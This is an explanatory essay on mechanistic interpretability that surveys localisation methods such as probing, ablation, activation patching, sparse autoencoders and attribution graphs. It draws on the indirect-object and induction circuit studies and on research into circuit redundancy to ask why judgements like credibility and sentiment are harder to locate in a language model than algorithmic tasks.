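# Why judgements such as credibility and sentiment are harder to locate in a language model than algorithmic tasks

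## How researchers locate a behaviour inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers record the numbers a network produces while working out an answer, change some of them, and observe how the answer changes. One basic aim is localisation, which means finding which parts of a model, or which stage of its computation, produce a given behaviour.

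Researchers have had uneven success in locating behaviours inside language models. A language model given the words "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" will continue with "Mary". The same model will answer yes or no when shown a news article and asked whether it is credible. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes how Wang and colleagues traced the first behaviour to a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019. There is a published diagram of the components behind that behaviour, but no comparable diagram for the credibility judgement.

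Completing the sentence about Mary and John is a crisp task because a short rule determines the one correct next word. Assessing the article takes a holistic judgement, which combines many cues (the outlet, the sources it names, the tone, the plausibility of the figures), none of them decisive alone. Why holistic judgements should be harder to locate depends a good deal on what "locate" means, which depends on how the models and the tools work.

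### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which keep a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a channel shared by the model's components. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Components in each layer add their outputs to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of that starting vector and all earlier outputs.

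The components are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, takes a weighted average of their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of that average at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the residual stream. The individual numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

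After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. Because that final matrix is linear, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the model's entire output as a sum:

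logits = (starting vector × U) + (each attention head's output × U) + (each MLP layer's output × U)

where U is the final matrix. Every component therefore has its own direct share in every logit. There is one wrinkle, a normalisation step that rescales the vector before the final matrix, and analysts usually deal with it by treating the scale as a constant.

Most experiments track the logit difference, the score for one answer token minus the score for the alternative. In the example above, that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because the components' contributions to a logit add up. A component that adds 2 to a logit adds 2 whatever the other components do, while the same addition can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.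 The logit difference can also measure a judgement. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, asked a model whether a page came from a credible, trustworthy news source and subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes". (They had also tried asking for a rating from 1 to 7, but dropped it because the answers were degenerate.) Researchers can therefore measure algorithmic tasks and judgements in the same unit, and use the same tools to study both.

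### The tools, and what each can show

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, they might record the residual stream vector at layer 10 for each of a thousand film reviews, label each review positive or negative, and fit one weight to each number in the vector. If the probe then classifies new reviews correctly, sentiment is decodable at layer 10, and the weights define a direction in activation space.

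A probe cannot show that the model uses the property. For this reason, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put probing on the lowest rung of a ladder of causal evidence, that of association. Liao and Cao ran into this problem with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They gave it screenshots of news articles that differed only in the masthead. A probe trained to tell high-credibility outlets from low-credibility ones was perfect at every layer, including the first, where hardly any computation has taken place, because it had learned to recognise the outlets' names. When the researchers gave each outlet an arbitrary label, probes still learned those labels with an average accuracy of 0.64. Liao and Cao then trained a regression probe on the credibility score and tested it on outlets absent from its training. Its fit varied between layers and was best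 at layer 19, with an R² of 0.79.

Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher replaces a part's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and observes how the model's performance suffers. If the logit difference collapses, the model's output depended on that part, at least for the prompts tested. Using the average disrupts the model less than using zero, which later layers may never receive in normal operation. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the models that score text during training, warns that zero ablation puts a network into unnatural states by construction.

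Redundancy is a harder problem for ablation. Some attention heads contribute little until another head is ablated, then replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups restore about 0.7 of the missing effect, so a head that normally contributes 1 logit would appear to contribute only 0.3.

Ablation is also blunt. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations register that the text is English, that the sentence concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and blanking a layer disturbs all of this at once. Activation patching changes one thing. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves its internal states. Then comes a run on the recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", during which the researcher overwrites one internal state with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome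 towards Paris, that state carried information about the landmark. The customary score is

transfer = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

with each term a logit difference. Suppose a donor article has a Yes-minus-No score of +3 and a recipient article a score of −1, and that after the patch the recipient scores +1. The transfer is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the patched state carried half of the difference between the two articles. A transfer of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way.

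The direction of patching affects which parts a study can find. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine an output that requires two parts, A and B, to work together. Copying a good state of A into a bad run restores nothing, because B is still bad, but copying a bad state of A into a good run breaks the behaviour. If either part alone were enough, the first procedure would restore the behaviour and the second would not break it. The first tests whether a state is sufficient and the second whether it is necessary, so a study that uses only one can overlook parts that matter.

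Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds parts that distinguish the two politicians but misses any part that represents, for both prompts, that the answer should be a country. The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda tried both swapping a key word for a similar one and adding random noise to the word. On the Mary-and-John task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. On factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

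Finally, what a patch can show depends on how much the researcher copies. A patch of the whole residual stream at layer 20 copies everything the preceding layers wrote there. In Liao and Cao's patching runs on mastheads, transfer at the last token stayed near zero through roughly the first 60 per cent of the layers, reached 0.37 at layer 19 and approached its ceiling in the late layers. This is good evidence about the stage at which the credibility signal arrives at that position, but it does not show which heads or MLP layers brought it.

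Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributes directly to the logit difference. It relies on the fact that the model's final state is a sum of component outputs. The analyst passes each output through the final matrix separately and reads off its share of the difference, so a single run of the model gives a value for every component. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a transformer that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. Individual heads lower the logits of digits already present in the row, column or box associated with that head, and raise the logits of absent digits. The method covers only direct effects, as its definition in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) makes clear. An early head that detects a repeated name and passes that information to a later head may get almost no credit, even though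 the later head would be useless without it.

All of these methods can treat heads and MLP layers as units, but those units are coarse. A single head typically does many unrelated jobs, and so does a single neuron. The standard explanation for neurons is that models store more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept represented as a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover those directions. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, and researchers guess its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. An SAE is trained without labelled examples, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

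Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations well, its features may not be the units the model itself uses, since a different set of features might reconstruct the activations equally well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, that SAE features were no better than neurons at isolating the variables behind a task.

A transcoder describes a step in the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders to imitate an MLP layer's mapping from input to output using sparse features. This makes connections between features easy to calculate. The direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position equals the earlier feature's activation, which varies with the prompt, times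 a fixed number that depends only on the trained weights.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed the attribution graph, which maps how strongly the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In one example, a model completed the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which ran through features that promote a word's first letter and ended at the answer. The method keeps the arithmetic linear by holding fixed where each attention head attends, so the graph doesn't show why the head attended there. Because each graph covers only one prompt, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a review by several laboratories on the website Neuronpedia, compare it to a program's execution trace. They recommend using interventions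 to test the hypotheses drawn from it.

### Three meanings of "localised"

These tools return different kinds of location, and much of the disagreement about judgements comes from using one word for all of them.

If researchers can localise a behaviour to a few components, the result is a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour when they ablate everything else. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark scores a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers relative to a baseline with every component ablated. Size matters as much, because the whole model is a faithful circuit of itself. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80 per cent of the performance with 1 per cent of the components than by one that recovers 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

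Researchers may instead localise a behaviour to a few features. In this case, a handful of dictionary entries accounts for the output, regardless of which heads or MLP layers wrote them into the residual stream.

A behaviour may also be localised to one direction in activation space at a certain layer, so that moving the residual stream along that direction changes the model's answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a researcher can test every head and layer, because their number is finite, but that doing so does not search the infinitely many possible directions. Finding the right direction takes an optimisation procedure, and usually labelled examples or a prior hypothesis as well.

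A behaviour can be located in one sense but not in another. Suppose the gap between the two earlier articles, which scored +3 and −1, came from a hundred components that each supplied one hundredth of it, all writing along the same direction. Patching any one component would move the recipient from −1 to −0.96, a transfer of 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Patching the position along the shared direction, after all hundred have written to it, would give a transfer of 1. An investigator who ran only the first experiment would report that the judgement has no location, while one who ran only the second would report an exact location, and both would be describing their data correctly.

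A single component can also produce outputs in different directions. The circuit for Mary and John includes heads that copy whichever name they attend to, and such a head's output for "Mary" points in a different direction from its output for "John". Features don't always correspond to directions either, because a dictionary may split a geometrically simple structure into separate features. Lindsey and colleagues give addition as an example. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs for the same task showed a collection of lookup-table features, each for certain combinations of inputs.

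The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables that a hidden vector encodes. Methods that estimate or optimise the importance of each connection did best at finding circuits. The best method for finding variables was a supervised technique that learns how to rotate the hidden vector until part of it lines up with a hypothesised concept. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a public contest built on the benchmark, also keeps the tracks separate.

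Credibility can therefore be localised, at least in part. Liao and Cao locate one ingredient of it, the outlet's reputation, at layers 19 to 21 of their model. They also report a direction there that changes the verdict when they steer along it, and interpretable features at layer 20. These findings identify layers, a direction and features, but not how attention heads connect to produce the judgement. Researchers have mapped such connections for the Mary and John task, but mostly not for holistic judgements.

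There are three explanations for why judgements such as credibility and sentiment are harder to locate than algorithmic tasks. The first is that a judgement is the sum of many weak contributions, so there is no small set of components to find. The second is that a judgement lies along a single direction in the residual stream, which researchers miss when they test components one by one. The third is that the difference comes from the datasets and tools, because researchers have studied algorithmic tasks with closely matched prompts and one-word answers, and judgements with messier material and less suitable methods.

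## Why indirect object identification and induction are easy to locate

Picking out an indirect object and continuing a repeated pattern are two standard examples of behaviours that researchers have located in a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the first through GPT-2 small. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

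The test sentences came from 15 templates, with names, places and objects filled in at random. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

### How GPT-2 small gets from "John" to "Mary"

The procedure starts at the second "John", where three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. This also signals that the name has occurred before. Four induction heads produce the same information, but they depend on two previous-token heads in earlier layers, which copy the identity of the first "John" onto the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads match the current name against that copy and attend to "went", which lets them signal position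 too.

All of this information is now at the second "John", but the model predicts the next word at the last word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) move the information there. They attend from "to" to the second "John" and write a vector that makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend from "to" to the names, mostly to "Mary" because of the S-inhibition heads, and copy whatever they attend to into the output.

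The other ten heads make the circuit more complicated. Two are negative name-movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to and so work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large penalties when it is wrong. The other eight are backup name-movers, which matter mainly when the ordinary name-movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Unlike ordinary activation patching, this technique changes only what one head sends to a chosen destination and holds the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and no answer was correct. They began with each head's direct path to the logits, where only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. They then looked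 for the heads that determine where the name-movers attend, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued towards the start of the model in the same way.

At each stage they also checked what the heads do. To test a name-mover, they took the residual stream at a name and passed it through the head's weights, as though the head attended only to that name. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

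The S-inhibition heads raised a subtler question, because their signal could identify the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which name and position pointed in different directions, and patched in the heads' outputs. The result was close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if the signal points to the original place and −1 if it points to the other name's place. Name is 1 for the original subject, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model now predicted "John" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary". Position has more than twice the weight of the name, so the heads mostly pass along information about position in the sentence.

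If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should also make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent without the added sentence. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone probably doesn't explain the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

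### How well the 26 heads account for the task

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's performance. They left the MLP layers intact throughout.

Faithfulness is a weak test on its own. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the damage. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the damage should be equal. If the model has spare components that the circuit leaves out, the damage to the model should be smaller.

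The 26 heads passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time, but the 13 heads did not. When the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, however, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The model's performance on the task therefore depends a good deal on something outside the circuit, or on some interaction that the diagram leaves out.

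A third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. Every head in the circuit accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, though some of the backup heads accounted for little more.

### Induction

Researchers had already found induction heads like the ones in this circuit in much smaller models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule these heads follow: if B followed A earlier in the text, predict B when A appears again.

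Suppose a sequence has A at position 1, B at position 2, then some unrelated tokens, and A again at position 9. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and copies A's identity to position 2. The residual stream there now contains B and a record that the preceding token was A. In a later layer, the induction head at position 9 compares the current token, A, with the records at all earlier positions. The record at position 2 matches, so the head attends there and copies B, which raises B's logit for position 10.

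The induction rule works for any tokens A and B, so Olsson and colleagues can identify induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a model can't rely on having seen similar text in training. They call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Induction needs two attention layers because the matching head uses the previous-token head's output, and one-layer models don't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each position's record automatically included information from the position before it, which replaced the previous-token head's function. With this change, one-layer models showed a sharp improvement in using earlier text that they had not shown before, and deeper models showed it earlier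 in training.

Olsson and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning. They define in-context learning as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, and measure it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of it. They did no ablations on their large models and relied instead on timing. Induction heads form early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just when in-context learning jumps. They point out that some other mechanism might form in the same window, and they class their evidence for large models as correlational.

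*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap with an experiment on synthetic token sequences, using models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With all induction heads ablated, the two smaller models predicted at chance level, while the largest did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence for the role of induction heads, although it comes from sequences where pattern-matching helps, and something besides those heads evidently helped the largest model.

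Even after researchers locate an induction head, the simple copying rule may describe only part of what it does. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random sequences and also match words across English, French and German. Another head attended to earlier lines with the same pattern of categories, such as a month followed by an animal, even when the words differed.

### Why the tools suit these tasks

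Both tasks suit the available tools unusually well. The answer is a single token, so the logit difference measures exactly what the researcher wants to explain. Swapping one name changes the right answer but keeps the rest of the sentence the same, so patching activations from one version into the other transfers little besides the information of interest.

Indirect object identification is also easier to locate because corresponding words line up across sentences. Wang and colleagues ensured this by using only names, places and objects that are one token long, so they could meaningfully average activations across sentences. They could then say that a head acts at the second mention of the subject in every sentence. News articles have no such fixed positions. A named source may appear in the second sentence of one article, in the thirtieth of another, and not at all in a third.

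The last step is easy to recognise because it is copying. When researchers pass a name-mover head's output through the model's final matrix, they get a name, and they can check whether the head attended to that name. This check would not work for a head that contributes a little to judging an article credible, because the head could not have copied the answer "yes" from the article.

The heads also depend on one another in sequence. Name-mover heads rely on S-inhibition heads, which rely on duplicate-token and induction heads, so researchers who find one group can trace its inputs to find the next. This would be harder if a hundred components each added something directly to the output, because tracing backwards would lead to all of them at once.

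Researchers picked indirect object identification and induction because they have these properties. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for choosing indirect object identification: the answer is one token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with existing literature. So the best-understood tasks are partly the ones researchers expected to understand. Sentiment looks easier to locate when researchers pose it in a similarly tidy form, for which they have found a circuit of nine heads.

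### Self-repair

Even here, removing parts one at a time is misleading. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers at once and expected the task to fail, since these heads write the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated, including the eight later labelled backup name-movers. The negative name-movers also counted less strongly against the right answer, and one of them began to count in its favour.

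The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four already acted much like name-movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the subject, and one tracked the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by setting a threshold on their effect after the ablation, and say that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit.

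They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer while a model recalled a fact, another layer partly compensated. Dropout may contribute in GPT-2 small, but it can't be the general explanation.

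McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. This could itself reduce the effect of an ablation, because when an ablation removes a component that raises the answer's logit, these layers might lower that logit by less.

Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a behaviour has no concentrated mechanism. Someone who had only ablated the name-movers would have concluded that they account for a twentieth of the behaviour, and might have inferred that many components each contribute a little to the task. Similarly, if ablating individual heads barely changes a credibility score, the score may be a sum of many small contributions, or backup heads may be taking over from the ablated ones.

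### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and questions whether a task has a single circuit. It searches GPT-2 for sets of edges (connections that carry one component's output to another) that can perform the task with every other edge set to zero, and calls each such set a "sheaf".

Their search gives each edge an adjustable probability of being kept. It then tunes these probabilities so that the chosen edges solve the task, the set stays small, and the remaining edges fail without it. After finding one set, they repeat the search with an additional cost:

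overlap penalty = (sum of the keep-probabilities of edges in the first set) / (number of edges in the model)

Reusing an edge from the first set now makes the solution worse, so the search looks for alternatives.

For indirect object identification, it found two sets of edges, one with 1,158 and the other with 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either set, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. On eight other datasets, including several on grammar, pairs of sets that solved nearly all the examples overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

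The two sets are not independent copies of the same mechanism. They share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of these sizes drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. More tellingly, when the researchers deleted only the first set, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are very important, or the many edges outside both sets interfere with the second set when the first is gone.

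Repeating the search 20 times gives more support to the idea of shared structure. The 20 sets had only 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. The 11 edges alone also achieved over 90 per cent accuracy. Chen and colleagues, however, take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

### Three edges that nearly solve the task

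Chen and colleagues extracted three edges from those 11. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to a head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model predicted the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

The head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name-movers, which in the intact model works against the right answer. A plausible explanation for its change of role is that, in the three-edge set, it receives information about which tokens are in the sentence but nothing to guide its attention, so it presumably attends to all positions about equally. It then lowers the logit of every name, and lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If so, the three edges succeed by counting mentions. That would be a real computation that uses GPT-2's weights, but not the main way the intact model solves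 the task.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model needs the three edges. Removing any one from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so none is essential by itself. Removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent. Deleting all three from the sets found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, it found no set with an accuracy above 80 per cent.

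They got around this by splitting the sentences by name order, and the search then found small, working sets without the three edges. But splitting the task also makes it easier. If every sentence has the order "Mary and John … John", the answer is always the first name, and a set of edges can succeed by copying the name in that position. The experiment shows that the three edges are not needed for either half of the task, but it is weaker evidence about the task as a whole.

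Chen and colleagues propose that there are so many alternatives because of superposition, the storage of many concepts as overlapping directions in the same space. Their proof treats each edge as adding a small amount to the output. The number of subsets doubles with each edge, so 30 edges allow more than a billion. With so many subsets, some that share few edges will add up to nearly the same total. The totals don't have to match exactly. When the full model gives the right answer, a subset will give it too if it shifts each logit by less than half the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest.

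The proof assumes that contributions add linearly near the prompts in question and leaves out the model's normalisation steps. It gives a reason to expect that many subsets of a large network could do a task, but it doesn't show that the intact model relies on all of them. Chen and colleagues say that the alternatives, unlike backups, are active during normal operation, but their main test sets over 95 per cent of the edges to zero, which is far from normal operation.

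The standard of success also affects how varied the circuits look. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when the edges only had to produce the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Part of the variety therefore comes from requiring only a correct choice between two names, which is a fairly easy standard to meet.

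### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can look different but work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper. They used a copying task close to induction, in which the model sees A B C D, some other tokens, and A B C again, and must predict D. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

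Makou and colleagues found little evidence that the circuits were specialised by band. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and different bands yielded different edges, but the band-specific edges also helped when the team ran circuits from one band on tokens from another. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Internal states were also interchangeable between bands. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects gave similar results.

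Redundancy would produce this pattern. Suppose a head receives the same information by two routes. A search that removes unnecessary edges will keep only one route, and a slight change in the data can change which one it keeps. The two resulting diagrams differ, but the head matches and copies in the same way in both.

Transfer between bands would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference. To check that they could, Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that different groups of components did the two jobs, and the same pipeline detected the difference in all six models. It could still miss very small effects, and Makou and colleagues did not examine individual token positions or features within components.

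They also found that a common way of scoring circuits can overstate accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The method keeps every edge that leaves a selected component, instead of only the edges that the search picked.

Their results make it reasonable to read many competing circuits as partial views of one mechanism. They don't show that this is true of Chen and colleagues' two sets, which concern a different task and come from a search designed to find circuits that differ. If the three-edge set does work by counting, it would be an exception to this reading.

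### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can be stable but not very specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including indirect object identification, addition and school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10 per cent of heads and MLP layers with the highest importance scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

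By this measure, circuits were consistent. A task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's components under one scoring method and 78.4 per cent under another. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under the first method, and 5.4 points more under the second.

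Li and Subramani found the reverse for individual MLP neurons, which were specific to a task but varied between examples. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4 per cent of each example's circuit.

The overlap between tasks comes largely from MLP layers, which many tasks use for general processing. Under the first scoring method, MLP layers made up over 90 per cent of the circuits in two of the models. The circuits also depended so much on the scoring method that the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than the first method's circuits for different tasks.

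Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, got a more encouraging result by comparing edges, the connections between components. Across five models, the circuits for a sum were similar whether it was written in digits or in words. Spelling out the same expression instead of calculating it used a different circuit, and the circuits for arithmetic and grammar were largely separate. This is compatible with Li and Subramani's findings if tasks share many components but connect them differently. But it means that a list of important components alone is a poor description of how a model does a task.

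### How much of the contrast survives

The 26 heads cannot fully explain indirect object identification on their own, because they depend on MLP processing that Wang and colleagues' diagram omits. The model still did well when they ablated any one MLP layer after the first, but ablating all of those layers together turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, they also found a few heads with a strong direct influence on the output, but not all of these attended to the two names. The circuit may be this clear partly because the model is small.

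The account of what information moves where is better supported than the claim that a crisp task has one small, complete and exclusive set of parts, which does not hold up. In GPT-2 small, a signal about the position of the repeated name passes from the second "John" to the end of the sentence and turns attention towards "Mary". When Wang and colleagues reversed both that signal and the signal for the name, the answer reversed. Other sets of edges can also produce "Mary", but that does not invalidate this result.

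Researchers mostly lack this for holistic judgements, and it is a fairer basis for comparison than the number of heads in a diagram. Indirect object identification has no unique circuit either, so the lack of one is not a good reason to call credibility unlocalised. The useful test is whether researchers can identify a few signals within the model, say what each one carries, and change the verdict predictably by changing those signals.

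## The view that judgements add up many weak cues

If a verdict is the sum of many small contributions, researchers who look for a few decisive signals will not find any. Suppose a news article names its sources, gives figures that agree with one another, hedges where the evidence is thin and appears in an established newspaper. Each of these cues makes the article a little more credible, but a reader could ignore any one of them and still trust it. A language model could learn to judge articles the same way, by giving each cue a small weight and adding them up, and no single step would decide the verdict. In the sentence about Mary and John, by contrast, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer.

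### Weak cues in human judgement

Psychologists have long described human judgement in these terms. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework that Egon Brunswik developed for perception and Kenneth Hammond extended to other judgements. In this framework, a person infers something they can't observe, such as tomorrow's weather, from fallible cues that are often correlated with one another. The framework separates how well a cue tracks the truth from how strongly it influences the person's judgement. In Hammond's 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' tested IQs was 0.47. Hammond could also calculate how closely each psychologist's estimates followed each of the four features.

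Psychologists have studied credibility judgements with this framework. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) starts from the finding that no behaviour always accompanies a lie. An earlier review had found that most of 158 possible cues had little or no relation to lying. One of the better cues is the number of details in a statement, which has a correlation of −0.20 with lying. People do use this cue, since its correlation with their judgements that someone is lying is −0.37. They still tell lies from truths only 54 per cent of the time, which Hartwig and Bond attribute mainly to the weakness of the cues rather than to people relying on the wrong ones.

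However, a cue that is a weak guide to the truth can still weigh heavily in the judgement. Judgements of lying correlated at 0.59 with an impression that the speaker was incompetent, and at 0.49 with an impression of ambivalence. These impressions presumably summarise many smaller behaviours, so people may combine weak cues into a few strong impressions before deciding whether someone is lying. If a language model did the same, researchers could look for representations of these impressions between the cues and the final judgement.

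Robyn Dawes gave a reason to expect that no single weight matters much. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he used graduate students' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how professors would rate them. Predictions from fitted weights correlated with the ratings at 0.38 on students left out of the fitting, while weighting the three measures equally gave 0.48. Across five datasets, even random weights did about as well on average as formulas fitted to human judges' own predictions, as long as each weight had the right sign.

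Different weightings of the same cues can give similar totals. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues with the same spread, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. If the same is true of the cues in news articles, a language model could predict text almost equally well with many different weightings. Training would then do little to concentrate the judgement in one place.

The same robustness weakens the evidence for the view. Dawes borrows the term "paramorphic" for a formula that reproduces a judge's verdicts without describing how the judge reaches them. Such formulas predict human judges' verdicts well, but this doesn't show that the judges calculate weighted averages. Similarly, a regression that predicts a language model's credibility scores from features of the articles would provide little evidence of how the model computes them. Language models have the advantage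 that researchers can also look inside them.

### Distributed representation

The idea that networks store information as many small contributions is older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, with distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

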